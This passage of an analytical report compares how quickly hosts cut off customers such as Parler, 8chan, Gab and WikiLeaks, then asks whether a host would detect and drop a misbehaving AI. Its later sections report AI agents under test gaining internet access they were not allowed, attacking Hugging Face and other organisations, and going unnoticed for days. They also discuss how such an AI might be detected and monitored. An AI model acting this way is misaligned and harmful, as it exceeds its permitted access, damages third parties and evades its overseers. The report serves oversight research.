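Google Cloud had made a worse mistake two years earlier, without any suspicion of abuse. UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, ran much of its business on a private cloud, a set of machines at Google reserved for it. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google staff set up the private cloud in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank, so the tool applied a default term of one year. When the year ended, the system deleted the private cloud without warning UniSuper, because it sent warnings only for deletions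 that customers had requested.

Sources disagree about when UniSuper's outage began. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) dates it from 29 April, and Capital Brief's *Google accidentally deletes UniSuper's cloud subscription* from 3 May. iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024) reported UniSuper's announcement that the first balances it restored would be those of 29 April, so the earlier date may be a misunderstanding. Members could begin logging in again on 9 May, and IT Brew's *Google Cloud accidentally deletes Australian customer's account* (2024) puts full restoration at 15 May. The outage therefore lasted about 12 days, or 16 if it began on 29 April.

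In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said that it had kept duplicates in two geographies and that the deletion had removed both. It credited backups held by another provider with limiting the data loss. Many commentators concluded that only those backups had saved the fund. Google later gave a milder account, in which the deletion affected one private cloud in a single region, and backups stored elsewhere in Google's own systems survived and helped with the recovery. Google was defending its reputation, but UniSuper's page now links to this account as a clarification.

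Google had no complaint about UniSuper, so there was no tolerance period. The case shows that a provider can accidentally remove a customer entirely, even one that complies with the acceptable-use policy.

### Routine cut-offs

Railway and UniSuper made the news because they were large and had done nothing wrong. Routine abuse handling is covered in the reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from hosts and other intermediaries. *OVHcloud — EU DSA transparency*, a transcription of figures from Europe's largest hosting provider, records about 3.3 million abuse reports between 17 February and the end of 2024, or more than 10,000 a day. Some 920,000 of these fell within the scope of the EU law, most of them about intellectual property.

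Cloudflare's figures are the most useful because they separate automated from human handling, though they cover material stored on its own servers, not the protection service that 8chan and Kiwi Farms used. In the second half of 2025, its systems automatically resolved 89% of phishing reports, up from 62% in the first half, and handled 94% of the copyright reports that led to action. The median time was under an hour for automated handling and 154 hours, or nearly six and a half days, for reports that people handled, including the time customers had to respond. While investigating copyright complaints, Cloudflare also automatically ended storage services for 59,843 related accounts.

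Other companies' figures vary widely:

| Operator | Period | Time to act | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, automated | Second half of 2025 | Median under 1 hour | Software |
| Cloudflare, other reports | Second half of 2025 | Median 154 hours | People, after notice to the customer where it applies |
| Gandi | February 2024 to February 2025 | Median 2.1 hours | Not broken down |
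| Akamai | First half of 2025 | Average 5 days | The customer, or software if the customer ignores the notice |

Gandi's *Digital Service Act* covers 24,691 notices sent to the company, a French host and registrar. Over two-thirds were about scams and fraud. Akamai's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that forwards each notice to the customer and automatically restricts the customer's traffic if the customer doesn't answer in time. Akamai's staff handle child abuse images, trademark cases and some copyright cases by hand, and they restrict child abuse images immediately. Akamai's five-day figure is an average, which a few slow cases can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with the medians. All these figures measure the time from a report to some action, often against a single file, and closing a whole account may take longer.

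Not all operators automate the decision to act. Advanced Hosting's *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026) says that software may flag material, but that a person reviews it before the company acts and lawyers are available for unclear cases.

Of the categories in Cloudflare's figures, threats of violence are the closest to the Parler, 8chan and Kiwi Farms cases. In the second half of 2025, Cloudflare received 176 reports of threats in material it hosted, and it or the customer acted on seven of them, compared with more than two-thirds of phishing reports. Many reports of threats may have been invalid or incomplete, and Cloudflare doesn't say how many. But software can recognize a fake bank login page much more easily than a real threat, and a person still usually has to review speech reported as dangerous.

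### How much of the delay is deciding?

Carrying out the cut-off took up very little of the delay in the 8chan and Parler cases. Cloudflare's automated handling takes less than an hour from report to action, including any checks by the software, so carrying out a cut-off is unlikely to take longer. An hour is about 0.03% of 8chan's 142 days and less than 0.1% of Parler's 53. Moderators who handle an ordinary complaint by hand take days, but that includes time for the customer to reply.

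However, the operators were not actively deciding for much of this time. For most of the 142 days in the 8chan case, Cloudflare had a policy of leaving such sites alone, and it seems to have actively reconsidered for about a day. Its policy was even more explicit in the case of Kiwi Farms. AWS spent most of its 53 days passing complaints on to Parler. How long an operator has tolerated a site is therefore a poor guide to how long it will wait once it starts to reconsider.

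Providers also choose how much notice to give. AWS had no technical reason to wait until 11:59 on a Sunday night, nor did Cloudflare to wait until midnight, and both could have allowed a month. Railway says Google's system gave it no notice.

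## What decides how fast a customer returns?

The sites in this table were offline for between a few hours and three months after a cut-off. Besides Parler, 8chan and Kiwi Farms, the table includes WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents, and Gab, a social network popular with the far right.

| Customer | Cut-off began | Who withdrew | Offline for | What it lost for longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
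| WikiLeaks | 1 December 2010 | Host, then DNS provider and payment companies | Hours | Its .org name for eight or nine days, and donations through PayPal, MasterCard and Visa |
| Gab | 27 October 2018 | Registrar, host and payment companies | About 7 days | 90% of its subscription payments, by that December |
| Kiwi Farms | 3 September 2022 | Protection companies, a domain provider, then networks | About 15 days, in two stretches | About half its activity, at the end of 2022 |
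| Parler | 10 January 2021 | Host, app stores and other suppliers | 35 days | Apple's app store for four months and Google's for twenty |
| 8chan | 4 August 2019 | Protection company, then its replacement's supplier | 89 days | Its former traffic rank, which it never regained |

The length of an outage is a poor predictor of lasting losses. Gab was back online in a week, but it could not collect most of its subscriptions because its payment companies had also dropped it.

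### WikiLeaks, December 2010

On Sunday 28 November 2010, as WikiLeaks began to publish US diplomatic cables, attackers flooded its Swedish host, Bahnhof, with traffic. WikiLeaks rented servers from Amazon Web Services, which had enough capacity to absorb the attack. The Associated Press (2010) reported that congressional staff called Amazon on Tuesday to ask about WikiLeaks, and that Amazon's servers stopped serving the site on Wednesday.

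In a statement quoted in CRN's *Amazon*, AWS denied that it had dropped WikiLeaks because of government pressure or the attacks. It said that WikiLeaks did not own the documents and could not have carefully redacted 250,000 of them, which was the whole collection. WikiLeaks had released only 272 cables by 30 November, according to newspaper reports cited in *A Free Irresponsible Press* (2011), a law review article.

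WikiLeaks still had servers at Bahnhof, so it was unreachable for only a few hours. eWeek checked public DNS records and found the site back at Bahnhof the same day (*WikiLeaks No Longer on Amazon EC2, Returns to Swedish Hosting Service*, 2010).

On Thursday EveryDNS, the DNS provider for WikiLeaks' .org domain, withdrew too. It said the attacks on WikiLeaks threatened almost 500,000 other websites, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Booted from US-based domain, WikiLeaks site finds refuge with Swiss Pirate Party*. WikiLeaks was soon running under a Swiss domain, but the .org domain did not work again until Saturday 11 December, after members of the group had found new DNS providers, according to The Next Web's *Wikileaks.org domain comes back online, helped by new DNS providers* (2010).

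WikiLeaks lost its host and its DNS provider in the same week, so its case shows the difference between layers better than a comparison of two sites would. When it changed hosts, it only had to update the address in its DNS record, and readers could keep typing the usual name, but they had to learn a new name when it lost its DNS provider.

WikiLeaks could still find hosts easily. Over the following days it also used OVH in France, a server belonging to Sweden's Pirate Party and, according to DW, the Stockholm host PRQ. *A Free Irresponsible Press* attributes the site's survival to this kind of movement, from systems under attack to ones the attackers couldn't reach. But a site that depends on small donations has few substitutes for PayPal, MasterCard and Visa, which suspended WikiLeaks on 4, 6 and 7 December respectively.

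### Gab, October 2018

On Saturday 27 October 2018, a gunman who had posted on Gab killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. DW's *Gab goes dark after Pittsburgh attack* (2018) reported that GoDaddy gave Gab 24 hours to move its domain name. CBS News' *Gab Gets New Domain Host, Back Online Following Synagogue Shooting* (2018) reported that Gab also lost its cloud host, Joyent, and its payment processor, Stripe. (The 2018 reports name Joyent as the host, though TechCentral lists Gab among the customers AWS cut off.) Joyent's service was due to end on Monday morning, but Gab went offline on Sunday and expected to be down for weeks.

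Gab was back online the next Sunday, 4 November, after the registrar Epik accepted its domain name, the Associated Press reported in *Website used by suspect in synagogue attack is back online* (2018). In a press release quoted in KUOW's *Gab, online haven for the Pittsburgh shooting suspect, finds new home* (2018), Epik's chief executive, Rob Monster, explained why he was helping. The new host did not have to explain its decision. *Gab.com Back Online* (Neylon, 2018) noted that Gab now sat behind Cloudflare, which concealed the host's identity, so critics could not contact the host. Cloudflare dropped 8chan nine months later.

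Gab's claims about its users don't show how much the week hurt it. It claimed 600,000 users in August 2018 and about 835,000 registered users by 13 December, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *How Gab Has Raised Millions Thanks to This Crowdfunding Company* (2019). But the center's *Weekend Read* (2019) reported that fewer than 20,000 accounts posted during one week in January. The center campaigned against Gab and said it was proud of its part in Gab's decline, although the count came from an outside analysis. Without a similar count from before the shooting, nobody can say how many active users left. The 90% fall in subscription payments is more reliable, because Gab reported it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Gab survived as a small business. Gab AI's *Form C-AR* (2026) lists five employees and revenue of about $1.7 million for 2025.

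### What sped up a return and what slowed it

To return, a customer first needs a copy of its own data. Vu and colleagues point out that operators of a standalone forum control the whole database and can restore it elsewhere, whereas a group on Facebook or Reddit can lose everything if the company deletes it. Backups at a second provider helped UniSuper, the Australian pension fund, recover after Google deleted its private cloud. WikiLeaks already had a second host set up, which was better than a backup. It also published documents that rarely changed, so any server with a copy could replace the original. A social network has to keep accounts, passwords and new posts consistent, so an outdated copy is much less useful.

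Parler and Gab show that a smaller customer can find a new host more easily. Parler's AWS bill was more than $300,000 a month. In January 2019 Gab was paying its host, Sibyl Systems, $1,175. Almost any hosting company had room for Gab, and a little-known one could take it without much risk to its other business. The very large providers that Parler approached had reputations to protect.

Parler is also the only one of the five known to have had trouble moving off technology specific to its provider, and the evidence for that is thin. Other customers reduced this kind of dependence afterwards or had already done so. Gab rebuilt its site in 2019 on Mastodon, free software whose developers objected but could not stop it. When the maker of Kiwi Farms' forum software withdrew the licence, the site's operators maintained the software themselves.

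Advance notice helps a customer that can use it, as Kiwi Farms used DreamHost's 14 days. Gab had at most two days, which was too short to find both a new registrar and a new host. WikiLeaks seems to have had no notice from Amazon but still returned faster than any of the others, because switching back to Bahnhof took only hours.

A site also returns only if somebody wants it back. The operators of Kiwi Farms kept repairing the forum throughout autumn 2022, whereas Parler's buyer shut the site down in 2023 though no host was threatening to drop it.

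8chan's outage fits poorly with the expectation that the speed of a customer's return depends heavily on which layer withdrew. 8chan lost only the companies in front of its servers, yet it was offline for two and a half times as long as Parler. Even without the 57 days that Watkins may have chosen to stay offline, its outage would have been about as long as Parler's. 8chan had a willing protection company in BitMitigate, but that was not enough because BitMitigate lost its own supplier.

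Five sites are too few to calculate how much each of seven possible causes mattered. The supply of willing substitutes seems to have mattered most. WikiLeaks had a substitute before it needed one, Gab found one in a week, Parler took five weeks and 8chan about three months. This explanation is partly circular, because a site that comes back has by definition found a company to serve it. But the cases do show why willing companies were scarce. Parler was too big for most companies, and a company that took 8chan risked losing the suppliers that kept its other customers online.

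### Where unwanted customers go

Epik, SkySilk and VanwaTech operate openly and accept customers whom other companies refuse. But they have limits. Epik took on Gab in 2018 but turned 8chan away in 2019, and SkySilk accepted Parler only after Parler had adopted stricter rules. Such companies are usually small and rent capacity from larger ones, which critics can also pressure.

Bulletproof hosts sell mainly to criminals, though the boundary with ordinary hosting isn't sharp. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* describes a range from providers that answer some abuse reports, to keep plausible deniability, to those that ignore every request. Such a host would have put a site like Parler back online, but made it harder for the site to attract advertisers and get into Apple's store, both of which Parler wanted.

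The remaining choice is to become a host, as Parler's owners and Joshua Moon of Kiwi Farms did. This takes money or skill, and it protects only against the loss of a host.

### Sanctions on Aeza and Media Land

Governments have begun to act against bulletproof hosts. On 1 July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Aeza Group, a host in St Petersburg. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* lists some of Aeza's customers: ransomware groups, sellers of password-stealing programs, and BlackSprut, a Russian drug market. Russian police had already arrested two of Aeza's owners over BlackSprut, and a third was running the company in their absence.

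The sanctions froze anything Aeza owned in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with it. They also covered any company in which sanctioned people together owned half or more. A foreign firm that kept supplying Aeza risked sanctions itself. In principle, this cuts Aeza off at many layers, since it applies to every American network, software vendor and bank.

Aeza took less than three weeks to respond. On 10 July Hypercore, a British company, obtained a new network number, which identifies a network to the others it connects to. On 20 July the security company Silent Push saw blocks of Aeza's internet addresses begin to move to Hypercore's network. Hypercore already had more than 2,100 addresses, an unusual number for a network ten days old.

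A customer that changes hosts normally receives a new address and has to update its DNS record. Aeza's customers may not have had to do anything, because their addresses stayed the same and a different network announced them. Silent Push tracked the addresses but did not measure whether any customer went offline during the change.

The United States and Britain added Hypercore to their sanctions lists on 19 November, 122 days after Silent Push noticed the move. They also listed Aeza's new director and sister companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The same day, the two countries and Australia sanctioned Media Land, the Russian host that had briefly carried 8kun, along with three of its leaders and three affiliated businesses, according to the Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025). Britain's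 National Crime Agency predicted in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) that this would make it harder for criminals to plan and profit from attacks. But in December, Vejnbender (2025) reported in *From Darknet to Disinfo* that the European Union, where Aeza had operated servers, had taken no action against Aeza.

In May 2025 the EU sanctioned the owners of another host, Stark Industries, a frequent source of Russian cyberattacks. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) found that Stark had rebranded and passed its assets to companies that its original hosting providers controlled. A year after the sanctions, Dutch authorities seized 800 servers and arrested the co-owners of two companies that had taken over Stark's equipment, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding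 Cyberattacks* (2026).

Sanctions make it harder to operate as a substitute host and scare off lawful suppliers. They work slowly against an owner who can register a new company in days, because each new company needs its own investigation. Vu and colleagues expected the same problem with court orders against the suppliers of Kiwi Farms. Seizing a host's machines is a harsher measure, but it works only if the machines are in a country whose police are willing to act.

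### Unit 8200 moved first

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 to discuss a dedicated section of Azure. According to the Irish news site The Journal, Microsoft maintained that nobody had told Nadella exactly what the data was.

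Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, it said it had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings. The Guardian's sources said it took them out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put them on AWS, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*.

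The September report, quoted by the German antimilitarist group IMI (2025), put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes. The August report had given 11,500 terabytes for July, mostly stored in the Netherlands, so the lower figure may leave out data held elsewhere. Copying 8,000 terabytes in one week would take a steady 106 gigabits per second, about a hundred times the speed of a fast home connection. Large data centres have links of that capacity, and a customer with money and a second supplier can use them, whereas size slowed Parler mainly because no supplier would take it.

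The unit got its warning from a newspaper, and Microsoft's review gave it several more weeks. The stored recordings probably had no downtime. The account of the move relies on anonymous sources and concerns stored files, which are simpler to move than running software. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that it was unclear how much disruption losing the other services would cause. It also quoted campaigners who complained that most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military continued.

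An operator that investigates in public before it acts gives the customer time to leave. AWS complained to Parler for weeks, which could also have given it time to leave, but Parler prepared too late.

### Where Parler's users went

A site's users can go elsewhere while it is offline. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, studied what Parler's users did while it was down. They used two panels of Americans whom the Nielsen Company pays to let it track their internet use, one of 76,677 desktop users and one of 36,028 phone users. Software on the devices records visits, so the data include people who read without posting.

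The researchers followed Parler and ten other platforms with looser rules than Facebook or YouTube, including Gab, Rumble, Telegram, 4chan and 8kun. The share of the phone panel using Parler each day peaked at 3.5% after the Capitol riot, up from no more than 0.25% in October. When Parler went down, use of the other platforms rose so much that total use of fringe platforms was higher than before.

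That rise might have come from newcomers who were curious because of the riot. To isolate the effect on Parler's own users, the researchers compared two groups. One had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 (135 people on desktop, 209 on phones). The other had spent more than three minutes on the other fringe platforms but less than that on Parler (265 on desktop, 387 on phones). They matched the groups on demographic characteristics and earlier activity, and dropped people who had no match.

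They then fitted a difference-in-differences model, *Y* = γ*P* + λ*T* + δ*PT* + ε. *Y* is whether a person visited a given set of platforms on a given day. *P* is 1 for days after the cut-off and 0 for days in December, *T* is 1 for Parler users and 0 for the others, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain. They wanted to estimate δ, the change among Parler users minus the change in the comparison group. Suppose Parler users' daily chance of visiting another fringe platform rose by 20 percentage points and the comparison group's rose by 9. Then the estimated effect of losing Parler, δ, would be 11 points.

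| Change in the daily chance of a visit, in percentage points | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 (95% interval −10.4 to −4.4) | −17.6 (−21.7 to −13.5) |
| Other fringe platforms | +10.9 (5.9 to 15.9) | +15.9 (10.2 to 21.7) |
| All fringe platforms, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

Parler's users made up for the loss by spending about as much more time on other platforms. Their use of mainstream sites such as YouTube did not change significantly, as the researchers expected.

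The result depends on the assumption that the two groups would have changed in the same way if Parler had stayed online. Their activity ran in parallel during December, which supports the assumption. But the Capitol riot and Trump's ban from Twitter came between the December baseline and the cut-off, and may have affected Parler users more than people who used, say, Telegram. That difference could account for some of the 10.9 and 15.9 points. The outcome measure also counts a one-minute visit the same as an evening's reading, so people may have kept visiting fringe sites but spent less time there.

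The study dates Parler's return to 25 February, although existing users could log in again ten days earlier. It counts those ten days as part of the outage, which probably makes the measured drop in Parler use slightly too small. The comparison ends on 25 February, so it doesn't show how many people came back once Parler was fully open.

Parler's reopening was disappointing partly because its readers had already found other places to go during the five weeks it was offline, including Gab, which had survived its own cut-off two years earlier. An outage is most dangerous to a site whose rivals offer nearly the same thing. Kiwi Farms seems to have lost few users to its largest competitor, perhaps because the threads they followed existed only on Kiwi Farms.

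Other groups lost activity when they moved. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* compares two communities' activity on Reddit in the six months before it banned them with their activity on Voat, a smaller site, in the six months after. Both heavy and light users generally posted less on Voat. But for the period after the ban, the study counted only posts on Voat. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this method underestimates activity after a ban, because people scatter to several places and some only read.

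## Would a host notice and drop an AI as quickly?

Anyone could read a threatening post on Parler, 8chan or Kiwi Farms and report it to the company behind the site, and many people did. AWS and Cloudflare therefore did not have to search for the harm themselves. An AI's harmful conduct may never appear on a public page. It might consist of commands sent to other companies' machines or private messages to one victim, and to a host it could look like ordinary computation. Somebody has to notice it and trace it to a customer before the host can decide whether to drop that customer.

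### Who noticed what in July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a large online library of AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by running commands on computers. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

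| Date in 2026 | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent getting internet access that it was not supposed to have |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff | Opened an incident after agents had crashed an internal service, repaired the service and let testing resume |
| 9 July | OpenAI's agents | Began using an outside company's servers |
| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | Suffered the intrusion and ended it |
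| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Received a security alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Connected the alert with the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Announced that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about two days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the discovery to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th. According to Tom's Hardware, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the discovery on Saturday the 11th, the day the agents got into its servers.

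OpenAI took longer to notice. Its alert came ten days after the agents had begun using outside servers, and it concerned OpenAI's own network, where the agents had stayed active for six days after Hugging Face shut them out. OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face about the attack on the 16th, without realising that its own models were behind it. By the time OpenAI found out, Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

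Two people gave Reuters a similar account, saying that OpenAI understood its role only after Hugging Face's announcement, at least a week after the first signs of trouble (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, carried by Aaj News). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July. The dates for the following week therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's own investigation and on anonymous sources.

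The delay looks much longer if it is counted from late May, when the OpenAI team saw warning signs. OpenAI then tolerated the problem for seven or eight weeks, about as long as AWS tolerated the posts on Parler. But AWS's staff understood the posts they were forwarding, whereas the leaders who handled OpenAI's 5 July incident did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

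OpenAI began stopping tests on the day of the alert. Nearly all of its delay came before anyone with the power to stop the agents understood what the agents were doing. Cloudflare, by contrast, had known about 8chan for months before it decided to act.

A host would probably have taken longer still. OpenAI could read the agents' commands and much of their written reasoning, which a company that only rents out machines normally can't. But these agents were taking a hacking test, so OpenAI's staff expected them to behave somewhat like attackers. The same behaviour from an ordinary customer might have looked more suspicious.

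Victims can't always raise the alarm either. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that its models had broken into three real organisations, none of which had noticed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Anthropic and the company running the tests had misunderstood each other about whether the models could reach the internet. If Anthropic had not kept and reviewed its records, the intrusions might never have been discovered.

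### The servers at Modal

The outside servers that the agents began using on 9 July belonged to Modal Labs, a New York company that rents out computing for AI work. Modal's technology chief told Fortune (2026) that one of its customers had left an application open, so anyone on the internet could run code on it. The agents used this application as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that Hugging Face amended its report to clarify that Modal's own platform was never compromised.

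Modal was in the position of a hosting provider whose machines are used in an attack. Its records would have led to a careless customer with no connection to OpenAI. If Modal had closed that account, the customer would have lost its service and the agents would have lost one base. The models would have kept running at OpenAI, which later said the models had broken into four accounts at four services.

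The public also learned of Modal's role late. Hugging Face's detailed report of 27 July mentioned only a "third-party provider", according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Reuters named Modal the next day, 19 days after the agents first used its servers. Until then, nobody outside the investigation could have complained to Modal about these agents, whereas people who wanted 8chan offline could look up who protected it and complain within minutes.

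An AI agent can therefore depend on two operators, one that runs the model and one that runs the machine where the model's commands take effect. Removing the agent from that machine resembles taking away one of Kiwi Farms' web addresses, because the agent may already have other machines. The operator that runs the model can stop the agent everywhere at once, as OpenAI did when it ended the tests.

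### What a host can see

Heim and colleagues examined what a cloud provider can learn about customers who rent large amounts of computing. The provider has at least their billing information and basic technical data on how they use its hardware. From these it could probably work out how much computing a job has used and what type of job it is, such as training a new model or running a finished one.

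The host could not learn much about what the model is doing. Heim and colleagues write that a provider can't currently check details such as the kind of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data. The same limit would apply to a model's answers. A thousand accelerators could produce similar bills and hardware readings whether they were generating recipes or fraudulent emails.

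Providers could inspect the jobs customers run, but customers have good reasons to object, since their data may include medical records or the weights of a model that cost billions to develop. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will help by letting a customer prove a particular fact about a job without revealing the rest. The idea needs more research before it could work for this purpose, and it is less useful when the customer has something to hide. Heim and colleagues also list evasion as an unsolved problem, because a customer could disguise one type of job as another.

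In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how outsiders might detect an AI operating beyond human control. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 14 specialists and rated 12 kinds of evidence. They judged that an AI copying itself across cloud servers would be a valuable warning sign, but that outsiders would have a low chance of seeing it, while someone with a regulator's access to private data would have a high chance. They gave little weight to activity that continues day and night at machine speed, because it is easy to imitate. Nobody has yet tested these expert judgements on a real case. The study came out on 23 June, 16 days before OpenAI's agents reached Modal's servers.

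Bollinger and colleagues think the best place to watch is the connection between an agent and the model that does its reasoning. The most capable models run at a few cloud providers, so an agent that relies on such a model has to send a request to its provider for every step. An agent that ran a freely downloadable model on rented accelerators would send no such requests, though its host would still see that the accelerators were in use.

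Bollinger and colleagues point out that the companies that hold this evidence are mostly not the ones looking for dangerous AI behaviour. OpenAI held the evidence and was looking for such behaviour, but it still missed the attack on Hugging Face for days because the right people either did not read the records or did not understand them in time.

### Checking who the customer is

A host that finds suspicious activity still needs to know who is responsible, and the email address and payment details used to open a cloud account prove little about who that is. The sign-up details for 8chan's relaunch, for example, were apparently fake.

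Heim and colleagues propose that providers of large-scale computing verify their customers' identities, as banks do. They cite a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that would have required American providers to identify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. They would extend the checks to domestic customers who rent enough computing for the most advanced AI. Providers would also record how much computing each customer used, so that investigators could trace a harmful system to a person or company.

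Such checks would have helped with some of the problems in the website cases. A provider that knew it was dealing with Jim Watkins could have decided whether to accept 8chan before the site began using its services, instead of finding out from a reporter. A customer dropped by one host would also have found it harder to open an account elsewhere under another name.

Identity checks would have done little about the July attack on Hugging Face. They establish who opened an account, not who is using it, so even a perfect check of Modal's customer would have identified someone who wasn't responsible.

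The proposed threshold is also a problem because it would limit the checks to customers whose computing costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This keeps the burden on everyone else low, but a host usually knows who its largest customers are already, apart from the occasional front company. An AI that had escaped its owner's control would more likely use small accounts, stolen accounts or a careless customer's open application, all of which fall below the threshold.

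The checks would also have to apply in many countries at once, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge, or customers who wanted to avoid them would rent elsewhere. Bulletproof hosts already make their money from such customers.

### A customer worth $11 billion a year

A host that has noticed the problem and knows which customer is responsible must still be willing to act, and here the leading AI companies differ greatly from the three websites. Parler paid AWS more than $300,000 a month, or about $3.6 million a year. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, an average of $11 billion a year, which is roughly 3,000 times Parler's bill.

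The figure comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed in autumn 2026 for its stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments in the 2 November version. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the suppliers' investments, based on the October version.

| Supplier | Minimum payments | Period | Average per year | Supplier's investment in Anthropic |
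|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | About $10 billion of shares bought under a March 2026 agreement, with up to $20 billion more available |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | About $5 billion of shares bought under an April 2026 agreement, with up to $15 billion more available |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Also a shareholder |

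Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the computers, although it can cancel parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft fails to deliver the computers. Its contract with Amazon equals about 19% of AWS's backlog (revenue that customers have committed to but AWS has not yet earned), but only about 12% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes that total from a later amendment.

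On that rough measure, AWS depends more on Anthropic than Anthropic does on AWS. But a cut-off would hurt Anthropic sooner, because it would lose working servers the same day, while Amazon would lose income spread over ten years. How long the harm to Anthropic lasted would depend on how quickly it could find substitutes.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it another reason to hesitate before cutting off service. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on the stake in the first quarter of 2026, and cited estimates that Amazon owns a mid-to-high-teens percentage of Anthropic. The prospectus points to a smaller stake. Zinner reports that the agreements limit Amazon to 12% and Google to 14.99%, though each can waive its limit, and that $6.2 billion of Amazon's loans had not been converted to shares because that would have taken Amazon over 12%. Even so,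 anything that stopped Anthropic's business would reduce the value of Amazon's assets.

Amazon and Google, Anthropic's cloud suppliers, also sell its models. They accounted for 47% of its sales in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). If Amazon cut off Anthropic, many of the customers who lost access would be Amazon's own. Parler had no similar protection, because AWS hosted it but did not resell it.

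### Reasons a host might still act

The same companies compete with Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". When accelerators are scarce, a cloud company with its own AI models might benefit from taking back the machines a rival uses. A cut-off for safety reasons would then look suspicious even if the safety concern was real. Parler had almost no evidence when it accused AWS of favouring Twitter, but a host that suspended a direct competitor would have an obvious motive.

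Suppliers also have little say over Anthropic as shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners, and reports that its co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A supplier that objected to how Anthropic ran its models could complain privately or threaten to withhold money, but it could not vote to change the company's policy, so its strongest means of pressure might be the servers it provides.

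The contracts make it expensive for a host to drop Anthropic suddenly. Anthropic can end its agreement with any of the three cloud providers if that provider seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. A suspension without good grounds could be such a breach, and Anthropic would then not have to pay the rest of the minimum. Anthropic also rents computing worth up to $120.5 billion from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. From early 2027, either side can cancel those deals with 90 days' written notice, while Parler had 28 to 36 hours. But a long notice period for cancellation does not by itself rule out a suspension like Parler's.

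Public pressure might also fall on the AI company instead of its host. Campaigners went to Cloudflare because the people running 8chan and Kiwi Farms refused their demands. After the attack on Hugging Face, researchers and executives pressed OpenAI itself for explanations. OpenAI had stopped the tests and locked the main model away, and by late August Axios was reporting that the company was delaying its next major release, so outsiders had much less reason to go to its suppliers. If an AI company refused to stop a model that was plainly doing harm, complaints would probably reach its hosts within days.

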